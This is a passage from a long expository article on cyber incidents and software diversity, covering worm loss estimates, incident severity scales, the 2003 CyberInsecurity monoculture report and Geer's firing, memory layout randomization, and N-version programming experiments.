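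McAfee's figure fails a different check, the cost per machine. Spread over 6,000 machines, $96 million is $16,000 each in 1988 money. At $25 an hour, that would pay for 640 hours of repair work per machine, or sixteen working weeks, yet most sites were clean within two days. Users' lost time could account for part of the gap. If each machine had eight users who did no work at all for two eight-hour days, the loss at the same hourly rate would be $3,200 per machine, or about $19 million in all.

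A reasonable estimate therefore ranges from a few hundred thousand dollars, counting only staff time, to perhaps $20 million, with a generous allowance for idle users. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss, so a better count of machines would not settle it.

### Code Red and the size of the economy

The usually cited estimate of Code Red's cost, including its later strains, is $2.6 billion. It came from Computer Economics, a research firm that sold data on technology costs to companies. The firm attributed about $1.1 billion to cleaning and checking computers and $1.5 billion to lost productivity. It calculated such totals from typical costs, like those of cleaning a machine or losing an hour of work, but published too little for outsiders to repeat the calculation.

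The $2.6 billion total works out to about $7,200 for each of the 359,000 machines infected in July 2001, or nearly $14,000 in today's prices. That is hard to believe for a worm that mostly hit home and small-business users. Restarting a computer removed the original worm from memory, and a free patch kept it from returning. The total may also include the time administrators spent checking and patching servers that the worm never reached. That time was a real cost, but if it is included, the total should not be divided by infected machines alone. The $2.6 billion is best treated as an upper estimate from a single firm.

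Dividing a loss by the size of the economy shows how much it mattered to the society that bore it. The dollar value of US output is about six times what it was in 1988, so McAfee's $96 million estimate equals about $580 million today as a share of the economy, compared with $270 million after adjusting for prices alone. The 1988 loss would have been about 2 cents for every $1,000 of US output that year. The Code Red estimate comes to about 25 cents, although some of that loss fell on other countries. Output statistics exist for every decade, so the reliability of this measure depends on the loss estimate. The measure also overstates lasting damage if factories and shops later make up the work they missed. Insurers have imagined cyber catastrophes that cost an affected region more than 1% of its yearly output, but Wheatley and colleagues noted in 2019 that none had yet happened.

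### Where one incident ends

Even with the same measure, incidents can rank differently depending on which losses are grouped together. Hinton (2026) reports in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* that a 2024 outage at CDK Global, a software supplier to car dealers, cost about 15,000 American dealers an estimated $1.02 billion. The average loss was $68,000. Counting each dealer's loss separately would turn this billion-dollar incident into 15,000 minor ones, raising the frequency of incidents but leaving the size of the largest almost unchanged.

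Wheatley and colleagues allow a breach at a shared supplier to be counted either as one event or as a set of linked events at its clients, and they regard the set as the richer description. A study of the largest incidents has to add up the clients' losses, since they all follow from one failure. If the study also keeps the list of clients, readers can see whether the total grew because more organisations depended on the supplier or because each lost more.

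The boundary of an incident is harder to draw when one group attacks several companies separately. In April 2025 attackers disrupted two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates such incidents, treated the attacks as a single event costing £270 million to £440 million. One group had claimed both, according to National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event*. A stricter rule that required a shared fault would have counted them as two smaller incidents. The Code Red estimate has the same ambiguity, since it includes the unrelated Code Red II.

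### Which losses count

Exposure is a count of those who had the flaw or received the bad code, and harm is a count of those who suffered damage. Ranking incidents by exposure can give the opposite order to ranking them by harm. In 2023 criminals stole data from more than 2,000 organisations through MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and exposed the data of around 64 million people. Computer Weekly reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre assessed three incidents in a trial the next year and found that the MOVEit theft had a close to negligible economic effect on the UK. The Centre rated the CrowdStrike failure highest of the three, although that failure exposed no personal records.

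Knock-on losses are those of customers and suppliers whose own systems still work. Leaving them out makes incidents that break many computers look larger relative to those that stop one important company. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) contrasts the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, where one company's stoppage affected more than 5,000 British organisations, with the CrowdStrike incident, which directly disrupted thousands of firms. Including knock-on losses makes the result depend more on modelling, because an analyst must estimate what each supplier would have sold and how much of that it will recover later.

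Insurance claims give firmer figures but cover only part of the loss. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* examined 69,683 American claims for incidents since 2019. The median loss was $83,000 among claims that led to a payment or a reserve. Verizon added back each policyholder's deductible but could not add uninsured losses or losses above a policy's limit. Large companies often stack several policies, and a claim on one does not show what those above it paid. Claims also take years to settle, and 60% of those from 2025 were still open.

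Policy limits distort the largest losses most. Only about 0.7% of all claims reached the limit. But among claims for software supply chain failures, the top 2.5% exceeded $100 million, and Verizon warns that these extreme figures are caps on coverage rather than the victims' true losses. Claims data therefore understate the largest losses most for incidents that spread through shared software.

It is uncertain how much they understate it. Cyberwrite, a company that sells risk models to insurers, compared ten large losses with $22 million, the threshold for the top 2.5% of large companies' claims. The losses were 2 to 140 times as high, and the largest was $3.1 billion, from the attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare. But Cyberwrite chose severe cases and compared them with a benchmark, not with what insurers paid for the same incidents. Hinton notes that when Cyberwrite adjusted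 the benchmark for each company's revenue, the shipping company Maersk's loss roughly matched it and two other losses fell below it.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in the incidents. Wheatley and colleagues found that breaches entered in one American database before 2010 had happened, on average, about 550 days before they were entered. By late 2012 the average delay had fallen to 190 days. The latest year in such a list is always incomplete, and the early years lack incidents that nobody had to disclose at the time. Restricting a study to large breaches helps, because they are hard to hide.

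Detection can also get worse from one year to the next. The German industry association Bitkom asks companies each year about losses from data theft, espionage and sabotage. *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range* (Hinton, 2026) reports that only 67% of firms could confirm a successful attack with certainty in 2026, down from 87% a year before. Bitkom replaced its usual single figure for losses with a range of €211 billion to €270.8 billion. The upper end includes suspected attacks above the normal number for the previous five years.

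### The Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale

Britain's insurance industry set up the Cyber Monitoring Centre partly so that insurers and customers could agree on what counts as a systemic event. The centre began publishing ratings in 2025, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each rating combines the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations with the total loss to those organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*. Category 3 covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion and requires more than 2,700 affected organisations. Category 5 requires losses above £5 billion and more than 136,000 organisations, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). These thresholds appear to be 0.1% and 5% of roughly 2.7 million British organisations, which would make the number of organisations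 affected a relative measure.

The Independent reports that the centre considers events that could cost more than £100 million and affect several organisations. According to Assured (2025), the centre's staff sort the victims into groups with similar costs, such as airlines or hospitals, and model the loss for each group. They use business surveys, flight cancellations, health service records and data on outages. A committee of experts then challenges the model and decides the category.

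The total includes lost business, repairs, ransoms and knock-on losses. It leaves out fines, legal liability and harm to individuals, partly because these take years to emerge and partly because a fine moves money from one party to another. Lawsuits and fines make up much of the cost of a data theft, so the scale will tend to rank thefts below disruptions. Martin, who chairs the committee, gave the example of the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company, which delayed medical treatment across London. The attack reached only category 2, but he considers it one of the most serious Britain has recently suffered because of its effect on patients.

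The scale has further limits for comparisons across decades. It covers only British losses and a handful of incidents since 2024, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion* reports that the centre plans an American counterpart for 2027. Unless the centre raises its thresholds with inflation, later incidents will reach a given category more easily. The scale's categories are also numbered in the opposite direction from those of the older British government scale, on which the National Cyber Security Centre uses category 2 for a "highly significant incident" and category 1 for something worse.

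### A rule for comparisons

A comparison across decades should give at least one absolute measure, one relative measure and one measure of harm for each incident. For the Morris worm, these could be 1,000 to 6,000 machines, 2% to 10% of the internet, and at least $172,500 in losses at two laboratories, in 1988 dollars. For Slammer, they could be about 75,000 machines, more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and a list of known effects, such as cancelled flights and failed cash machines. Such a list is more useful than an unsupported total. The percentages for the two worms have different denominators, so comparing them directly would require a common one. Slammer's 75,000 machines were less than 0.1% of the whole internet, far below even the lowest estimate for the Morris worm.

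## The 2003 report on Microsoft's monopoly and the argument over software diversity

On 24 September 2003, six weeks after the Blaster worm appeared, seven computer security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), blaming the dominance of Microsoft Windows for much of the internet's exposure to such attacks. They asked governments to limit how much of any critical industry could run on one operating system. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, said that researchers had been making the same point since the Morris worm. Unlike the earlier warnings, the report named a company, and the principal author lost his job.

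### From market share to cascading failure

The argument begins with Windows' share of the client software sold to American consumers, which in 2002 was 94% by one estimate and above 97% by another. A flaw in Windows therefore existed on nearly every personal computer.

Geer and colleagues held that Microsoft kept this share by making it hard for users to leave. It connected its applications to Windows through complex, undocumented interfaces that it could change at any time, so competitors could not write replacements. People who had to exchange Office documents needed Office and therefore, in practice, Windows. Geer and colleagues considered this deliberate. Apple had built its Safari browser from an easily replaced component that other programs could also use, which suggested that Microsoft had no technical need to bind its own browser so tightly to Windows.

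They also argued that tight integration made the code worse. Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as their competitors, and by the rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, they expected 15 to 35 times as many flaws. Later counts do not support this. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) reports 495 recorded flaws for Windows 2000 between 1994 and 2011, against 444 for Red Hat Linux, 426 for Solaris and 153 for OpenBSD. Known flaws are an imperfect guide to all flaws, but a fifteenfold gap should have been visible. The case against monoculture does not depend on this claim, because even a program of average quality can cause trouble if everybody runs it.

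The last premise concerns how failures spread. An attack can threaten a whole society by disabling something unique, such as an air traffic control system, or by cascading from one ordinary machine to the next. Owners of unique systems can guard them heavily, but nobody can do that for millions of home computers, and spare computers do not help if they share the flaw of the ones they replace. Geer and colleagues concluded that only different kinds of software could contain a cascade. Patching was too slow. Microsoft had issued 39 patches by mid-September, about one a week, and home users could not keep up, while operators of critical systems did not dare to install patches without testing them.

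Slammer was one of the report's main examples of a cascade, but it fits the argument less well than Blaster does. It attacked database software that most Windows computers did not have, so the relevant monoculture was far smaller than Windows.

The seven wanted governments to forbid any operating system from running on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and to offer Office on Linux and Apple computers with the same features as on Windows. They thought users harmed by security flaws should be able to sue. They rejected splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, since each would still have a monopoly.

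### Geer's dismissal

Dan Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy that had Microsoft as a client. On Wednesday, the day the report was published, he told reporters that the views in it were his own, not his employer's. On Thursday @stake announced that he had left and gave his last day as Tuesday. According to Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, the company said that it had not known about the report before publication and that Microsoft had not pressured it.

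Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) quotes an unnamed @stake official who confirmed Geer's firing and said it was "a matter of ethics and respect for clients", not of the report's content. People close to the company said that it had backdated the dismissal. That would explain how @stake could have fired Geer over a report it first saw on Wednesday, even though the dismissal was dated Tuesday. Geer said the intersection of the company's statements was "the null set".

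Microsoft denied any involvement in the firing. In Fisher's *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (2003), Geer said that nobody would ever be able to establish whether Microsoft had played a part, and that a powerful customer may not need to make a phone call. He had asked nine academics to sign the report, and he said all of them thought it too risky for someone in their position. One of the researchers he approached, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, said he had declined for other reasons, but he called for an outcry over the firing.

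The seven had weakened their position by publishing through the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle. They said the association had not paid them, but it wrote an introduction that attacked Microsoft more harshly than they had. Microsoft had helped found Americans for Technology Leadership, the group that denounced the report most loudly.

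Some critics addressed the report's substance. Chris Wysopal, @stake's research director, accepted that diversity is part of a good defence, but pointed out that people still used TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, even though flaws in them affect every computer online. Sean Sundwell, a Microsoft spokesman, complained that the report left out the advantages of a monoculture. In 2004, Geer debated Scott Charney of Microsoft at a conference of system administrators in Boston. IT World Canada (2004) reported that about two-thirds of the audience preferred more diversity, both before and after the debate.

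### What a second platform costs

In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith, a security architect at Microsoft, replied to Geer that organisations standardise to save money on buying, running and maintaining computers. A company with its own custom programs would have to rewrite them for each platform. He noted that airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible, even though a design defect could ground one of them. Two platforms also have two sets of flaws, so the same staff must follow more announcements and test more patches. *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?* (O'Grady, 2003) reported that the research firm Gartner nevertheless advised organisations to use other platforms for certain purposes as a defence against attacks on Windows.

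The airline comparison supports Aucsmith for a single company but not for an industry. If regulators ground one type of aircraft, an airline that flies only that type has to stop flying, but passengers can book with airlines that fly other types. Geer's proposed cap would have allowed the same arrangement. Half the banks in a country could run one system and half another, and no bank would need to train its staff on both.

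However, few banks would volunteer to use the less popular system. Mark Stamp's *Risks of Monoculture* (2004), which Neumann published in *Inside Risks*, a column on computing hazards, describes a tragedy of the commons. The internet as a whole would be safer with more variety, but each buyer gains from choosing the popular product because support for it is easiest to find.

Schneier had changed his emphasis by 2010, when he and Marcus Ranum, the security engineer who had been the 2003 report's best-known critic, revisited their dispute. He now also raised a security objection to diversity, writing that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so variety gives an attacker more components to try.

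Whether variety helps therefore depends on what it takes for an attack or accident to cause harm. Suppose a complete failure would cost a firm $10 million, and each platform has an independent 10% chance a year of a flaw that takes over or disables every computer running it. The firm can run one platform on all its computers or split them evenly between two.

| How the loss grows | Expected yearly loss, one platform | Expected yearly loss, two platforms |
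|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the computers affected | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| With the square of the share affected | $1.0 million | $0.55 million |
| Any successful attack costs the full $10 million | $1.0 million | $1.9 million |

The second row describes a firm that can operate with half its computers but not with none. A second platform is worth up to $450,000 a year to that firm. The third row describes a firm with one valuable database that every computer can reach. Adding a second platform nearly doubles this firm's risk, because a thief can reach the database by breaking into either platform.

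Pei-yu Chen, Gaurav Kataria and Ramayya Krishnan developed a more detailed economic model in 2011. In their model, machines that fail together wait in line for the same repair staff, so joint failures cause more downtime than the same number of separate ones. A firm that considers only the convenience of compatible software will standardise too much. Diversifying is worthwhile when the savings from reduced downtime exceed the cost of running several systems, which is less likely for a firm that can repair machines quickly.

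The second row also requires that either half can do the other's work. A column in Communications of the ACM questions the case for non-Windows systems and describes diversity as a proven route to reliability when combined with redundancy. A hospital that keeps patient records on Windows and laboratory results on Linux has diversity without redundancy, so a failure of either system can stop its work.

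### Three types of attack

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, who ran the 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, divided attacks into three types. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in setting up a machine, technology attacks exploit errors in the software, and trust attacks exploit the access that one machine grants another. They concluded in the workshop report that a monoculture defends well against configuration attacks but makes technology attacks worse. Variety makes trust attacks easier because an intruder who breaks into any computer in an organisation can use it as a base for reaching the others, which usually trust it more than they trust outsiders.

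In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) expected that once the Air Force had fixed its badly configured machines, attackers would start looking for flaws in the software that all its desktops shared. With this in mind, they again favoured a monoculture with automatic variation between copies. For trust attacks, they recommended giving each machine access only to what it needs. That remedy also weakens Schneier's objection, since breaking into the weakest component gains an attacker less if it does not give access to the others.

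A uniform network may also make attacks easier to detect. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that many copies of one program should share the work of monitoring for attacks, with any copy that detects one alerting the others. A mixed network would have fewer copies of each program to share the work and benefit from each alert.

### How many platforms would stop a worm

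Even critics of the monoculture doubted that the market could supply enough alternatives. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about 10% of its machines to any one flaw, but he thought it nearly impossible to find more than three such systems. Schneier contrasted the small number of operating systems with the hundreds of potato varieties traditionally grown in South America, and wrote that "two is little better than one".

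The worm equation gives a rough estimate of how many platforms would be needed to stop a worm from spreading. If all platforms are equally common and a worm can attack only one of them, adding a second platform halves both the number of possible victims and the worm's initial growth rate. With 37,500 vulnerable machines instead of 75,000, Slammer would have infected 90% of them in about five minutes instead of three. If owners had cleaned infected machines after a day, stopping the spread would have required more than 43 platforms for Code Red and about 7,000 for Slammer.

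Even if a cap of 50% had not stopped a worm, it would have left half the machines in each critical industry running after an attack on one platform. That benefit would shrink if attackers prepared for both platforms, as Morris did when he included versions of his worm for two types of computer.

These numbers apply to worms that can probe any address. A program that spreads only between regular contacts, such as people who email one another, is easier to contain. If every computer has ten contacts and runs one of two platforms at random, about five of its contacts run the same software, and the program can still spread widely. With more than ten platforms, the average number of contacts running the same software falls below one, and most outbreaks stay small.

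In 2004, Adam O'Donnell and Harish Sethu simulated a network in which neighbouring computers ran different programs, much as a mapmaker gives adjoining countries different colours. An attack on one program could not easily spread between neighbours, and careful placement of the programs confined it better than random placement did. But careful placement requires someone who knows the network and can decide what each person runs. That same year, someone signing as sean, who had run other simulations, asked network operators whether such diversity was feasible, given its cost and the shortage of competing products in a market where Cisco alone sold 86% of routers.

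### Potatoes and computers

Many writers on monoculture cite the Irish famine of the 1840s, when a disease destroyed a crop of genetically identical potatoes. Ranum thought the comparison was poor and in 2005 called the concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous". Schneier came to agree with part of his criticism, because computers with the same operating system differ more than cloned potato plants do. Defenders can also distribute a software patch within days, which farmers cannot do for a crop.

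In its review of the 2010 exchange, the security research firm Securosis highlighted Ranum's point that attackers had broken into systems every week for 15 years and the internet still worked. The firm attributed this mainly to companies restoring their data from backup, installing the patch and carrying on. It added that all software has flaws, so a market of many small vendors would also have produced plenty of victims.

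The biological comparison understates the danger in one respect. Stamp pointed out that diseases find their victims at random, while a person who writes a worm can choose the most common target and cause the most spectacular damage. The argument for diversity does not need the analogy, since Blaster had already shown what one shared flaw can do. How much a second platform would have helped depends on whether it had the same flaw.

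### Flaws that operating systems share

Garcia and colleagues examined 2,270 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database listed for 11 server operating systems. For each pair of systems, they counted the flaws listed for both. They then repeated the count for a server without ordinary applications, including only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network.

| Pair of systems | Known flaws in each | Shared flaws | Shared by stripped-down servers, over a network |
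|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 and 560 | 2 | 2 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 and 560 | 2 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 and 90 | 0 | 0 |

Operating systems with a common ancestor share many flaws because they share code. Windows 2008, for example, shared 84% of its flaws with Windows 2003. Very few flaws are common to unrelated systems. Among stripped-down servers, only seven flaws affected four or more of the 11 systems, and the most widespread, in the handling of TCP connections, affected six. That flaw let an attacker interrupt service but not steal or alter data.

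An earlier version of the study, *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011), tested whether past data could identify good combinations of operating systems. The researchers considered a service that runs on four servers and keeps working if an attacker controls any one of them. Using flaws published up to 2005, they chose the safest single system, Debian, and the most varied set, which was Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. Between 2006 and 2010, nine new flaws would each have exposed all four Debian servers, while only one would have exposed more than one server in the varied set.

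The same figures also support the argument against diversity. Over the whole period, Debian had 25 flaws that an attacker could have used over the network against a stripped-down server, while the four systems in the varied set had about 286 between them. A thief who needed access to only one server would therefore have had more than ten times as many flaws to choose from in the varied set. But a saboteur who had to defeat two of its servers would have found almost no flaws that worked on both.

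Some shared flaws are probably missing from these counts, because the database does not always list every affected product. The 2011 version put the TCP flaw in nine systems, not six. The database records flaws, not attacks, so the counts do not show how often anyone exploited the flaws. All 11 systems were server systems, whereas the 2003 report was mainly about desktops.

### Random memory layout

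The most widely adopted form of diversity let people keep the products they already used. Stamp had described the idea as a thought experiment in which a vendor gives each customer a copy of a program that does the same job with different code. Each copy might still contain the same buffer overflow, but an attacker would probably need a different attack for each.

Operating systems provide some diversity by randomizing memory layout. A buffer overflow attack typically sends the program to an address that the attacker has chosen. If every copy of the program occupies the same place in memory, the same address works on every computer. Randomization puts the program, its libraries and its data in different places on each computer, usually whenever the computer or the program starts, so the attacker's address points to the wrong instructions. According to Schneider and Birman, an attack on such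 a program typically stops after two to four instructions, and the program crashes.

OpenBSD and Linux introduced versions of this defence before Microsoft built it into Windows Vista, which it released to consumers in January 2007. Apple and Android phones later included it too. In eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer said Microsoft's new direction gave him a sense of "total vindication", although the near-monopoly was unchanged.

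Windows Vista placed its system libraries at one of 256 positions, so an attacker's guess had a 1 in 256 chance of being right. The same protection on Slammer's target would have made the worm's growth rate 256 times lower, even if the worm had varied its guesses and crashed databases had restarted at once. Its doubling time would have increased from 8.5 seconds to 36 minutes, and it would have taken about twelve hours to reach 90% of the machines. No government could have achieved the same diversity by creating 256 competing databases. Wrong guesses would still have crashed databases, however, and the workshop participants warned that the defence turns thefts and takeovers into outages. That makes it a poor defence for an air force that needs its computers during a battle.

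The protection also only makes a successful attack less likely. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues defeated a version of it on a web server by guessing, in under four minutes on average. The server replaced each crashed process with one that had the same layout, so every wrong guess eliminated a possibility. Newer 64-bit computers have far more possible positions, but an attacker can use a second flaw to find the program. Some researchers have proposed varying the instructions as well as their location. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) argued that vendors could now give each customer a different copy, since cloud computers could produce the copies and the internet could deliver them.

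These methods all leave the program's logic unchanged, so every copy shares any mistake the designers made in it, wherever the copy sits in memory. Random layout would have hindered the Morris worm's attack on the finger program, but not its use of sendmail's debugging mode or its password guessing. It also gives no protection against a faulty update. If a vendor sends every customer a file that the program cannot process, every copy fails.

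### The argument after July 2024

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 revived the argument of 2003, though this time the failure involved no attacker and did not spread from one computer to another. It came from a security product that organisations had installed to protect themselves, and it stopped Windows computers while Apple and Linux machines kept working. A second platform would therefore have helped in the way Geer had described, but twenty years of progress in artificial diversity made no difference.

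The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, again called for more variety and competition. Architecture & Governance's *Software Monocultures* replied that uniformity still improves security overall, because when hundreds of computers run the same software, administrators can easily spot the one that starts downloading scripts from a suspicious site. The article concedes that companies which had standardised on Windows and CrowdStrike went completely offline. Its argument applies to attacks, where early detection limits the damage. A faulty update makes every computer malfunction at once, so the problem is already obvious and detecting it does not get the computers running again.

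The dispute over Microsoft's interfaces also returned in 2024. Geer and colleagues had wanted Microsoft to open Windows to its competitors. Now a Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company could not close off the core of Windows because a 2009 agreement with the European Commission required it to give other security companies the same access as its own products. Critics answered that Microsoft could have moved all security products, including its own, out of the core and onto a safer interface. That would have kept access equal, as competition requires, without letting one supplier's mistake stop the whole computer.

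## N-version programming and whether different versions fail independently

Random memory layout doesn't remove mistakes in a program's logic, so every copy still has them. Protecting against these mistakes requires programs written by different people. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a method they called N-version programming. Several teams, often three, write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions then run on the same input, and a simple program called a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority's answer. With three versions, a mistake in one has no effect if the other two are right.

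Engineers already used voting to protect against hardware faults, since identical machines rarely break down at the same moment. But as Avižienis points out, copying a program also copies its dormant faults. Identical copies still sometimes help, because many faults appear only when a machine is in a particular state. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. They survived 82% of software failures because the second copy was usually in a different state from the first.

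### What independence would give

Suppose each of three versions fails on a given input with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two versions fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the versions fail independently, a majority vote among three versions fails on about three inputs in a million, so it is over 300 times as reliable as a single version. With five versions, the vote would fail on about one input in 100 million.

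Such figures attracted designers of safety-critical systems, who cannot demonstrate very high reliability by testing. Aviation rules are usually taken to allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flying hours. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, by the statistics that Littlewood and colleagues set out. If versions failed independently, engineers could test each one to a modest standard and calculate the reliability of the combined system from the results.

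### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Earlier projects had found faults common to two versions, but none had tested independence statistically. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check radar echoes against 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

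The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results for each input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They counted any discrepancy as a failure. Since each input represented an unusual event on the radar, they estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about 20 years of use.

Most of the 27 versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The versions failed 702 times on average, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

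To test whether the versions failed independently, Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate the chance that none would fail on a given input and the chance that exactly one would. The remaining probability is the chance that two or more would fail together. If failures were independent, there would be about 127 joint failures over a million inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

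Shared teaching does not explain why versions failed together. One version from Virginia and one from California failed on the same 325 inputs, although only about two shared failures would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently.

The researchers found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. Four programmers had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding made them differ in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but tested only for zero degrees and forgot 180. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity in the specification that could have caused these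 errors. Some parts of the problem were simply harder than others, and when asked, the students had named much the same parts as difficult.

### The dispute

Avižienis and several of his former students objected that the programmers had followed no disciplined process and that both the program and the tests were too small. In their own experiment, teams had written flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

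In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics were wrong to count identical faults, because two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes. The critics had not reported how often their versions failed together. Their specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. A NASA study of 20 versions, in which one of the critics took part, had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

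The reply is convincing on independence, which only the 1986 experiment and the NASA study had tested. It leaves open whether professionals working on a larger system would make fewer mistakes in common. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the versions of their program did not fail independently, and had said explicitly that they were not concluding the method was useless.

### Why separate work does not bring independence

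Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why versions written in complete isolation should be expected to fail together. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. This share measures how difficult the input is. A randomly chosen version fails on a randomly chosen input with probability

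p = E[θ]

where E means the average over all inputs. For any one input, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance. If the two versions failed independently, the result would be p² alone. Because variance is never negative, separately developed versions cannot, on average, fail together less often than independent ones would, and they match that rate only if every input is equally difficult.

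Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a difficult input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on an average of one input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 1% of the difficult inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the one in a million that independence predicts, even though the programmers never communicated. A majority vote among three versions fails on 280 inputs in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single version and three for a vote among versions that fail independently.

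The variance equals r p(1 − p), where r is the correlation used earlier for the thousand organisations. In this example r is about 0.1. The r calculated from Knight and Leveson's counts is only about 0.02, yet an average pair of their versions failed together on 13 inputs in a million, about 26 times the p² expected if versions failed independently.

Adding versions reduces the chance of failure less than it would if versions failed independently. In one case that Eckhardt and Lee worked out, getting that chance below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. Voting can also make failure more likely. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a majority vote among three gets it wrong 65% of the time, and this rate rises toward 100% as more versions are added.

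### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that an input may be difficult for one team and easy for another. With methods A and B, the result becomes

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

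The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, if each method had trouble with a different 1% of inputs, the two versions would never fail together, which is better than independent failure. If half of the difficult inputs were the same for both, joint failure would still be 50 times as likely as under independence.

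This gives managers a reason to require different algorithms or data structures, which researchers call enforced diversity, instead of relying on the random diversity that comes from teams working separately. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) traces the distinction to work published in 1991. Enforced diversity is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows beforehand which inputs a method will make difficult.

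### Whether imperfect diversity is worth buying

In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton asked whether a buyer does better with several average versions or one good version. He compared data from existing systems and concluded that several versions were clearly better, even though their failures were correlated.

Knight and Leveson's own results support him to some extent. By their counts, a vote among three of their versions would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, averaged over all 2,925 possible trios, which is about 19 times fewer than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures more than 600-fold. A 19-fold improvement is still large, though, and it is far from obvious that spending three times as much on a single version would achieve it.

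Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that diverse software was more reliable on average in the known experiments. In their 2001 review, they add that the public evidence is not enough to tell whether other methods would have done as well for the same effort. Three versions cost three times as much to write, but some testing costs less because engineers can find faults by comparing the versions' outputs. Using several versions also reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. Six of the 27 student programs never failed, but a buyer could not have identified them from the 200 acceptance tests and might have chosen the one that failed 9,656 times.

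### Aircraft, railways and Ethereum

Two versions are enough to detect an error but not to tell which version made it, so they suit systems that can stop safely. The Airbus A310 used two programs on different processors to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two control programs gave different outputs. A system that must keep working needs a third version.

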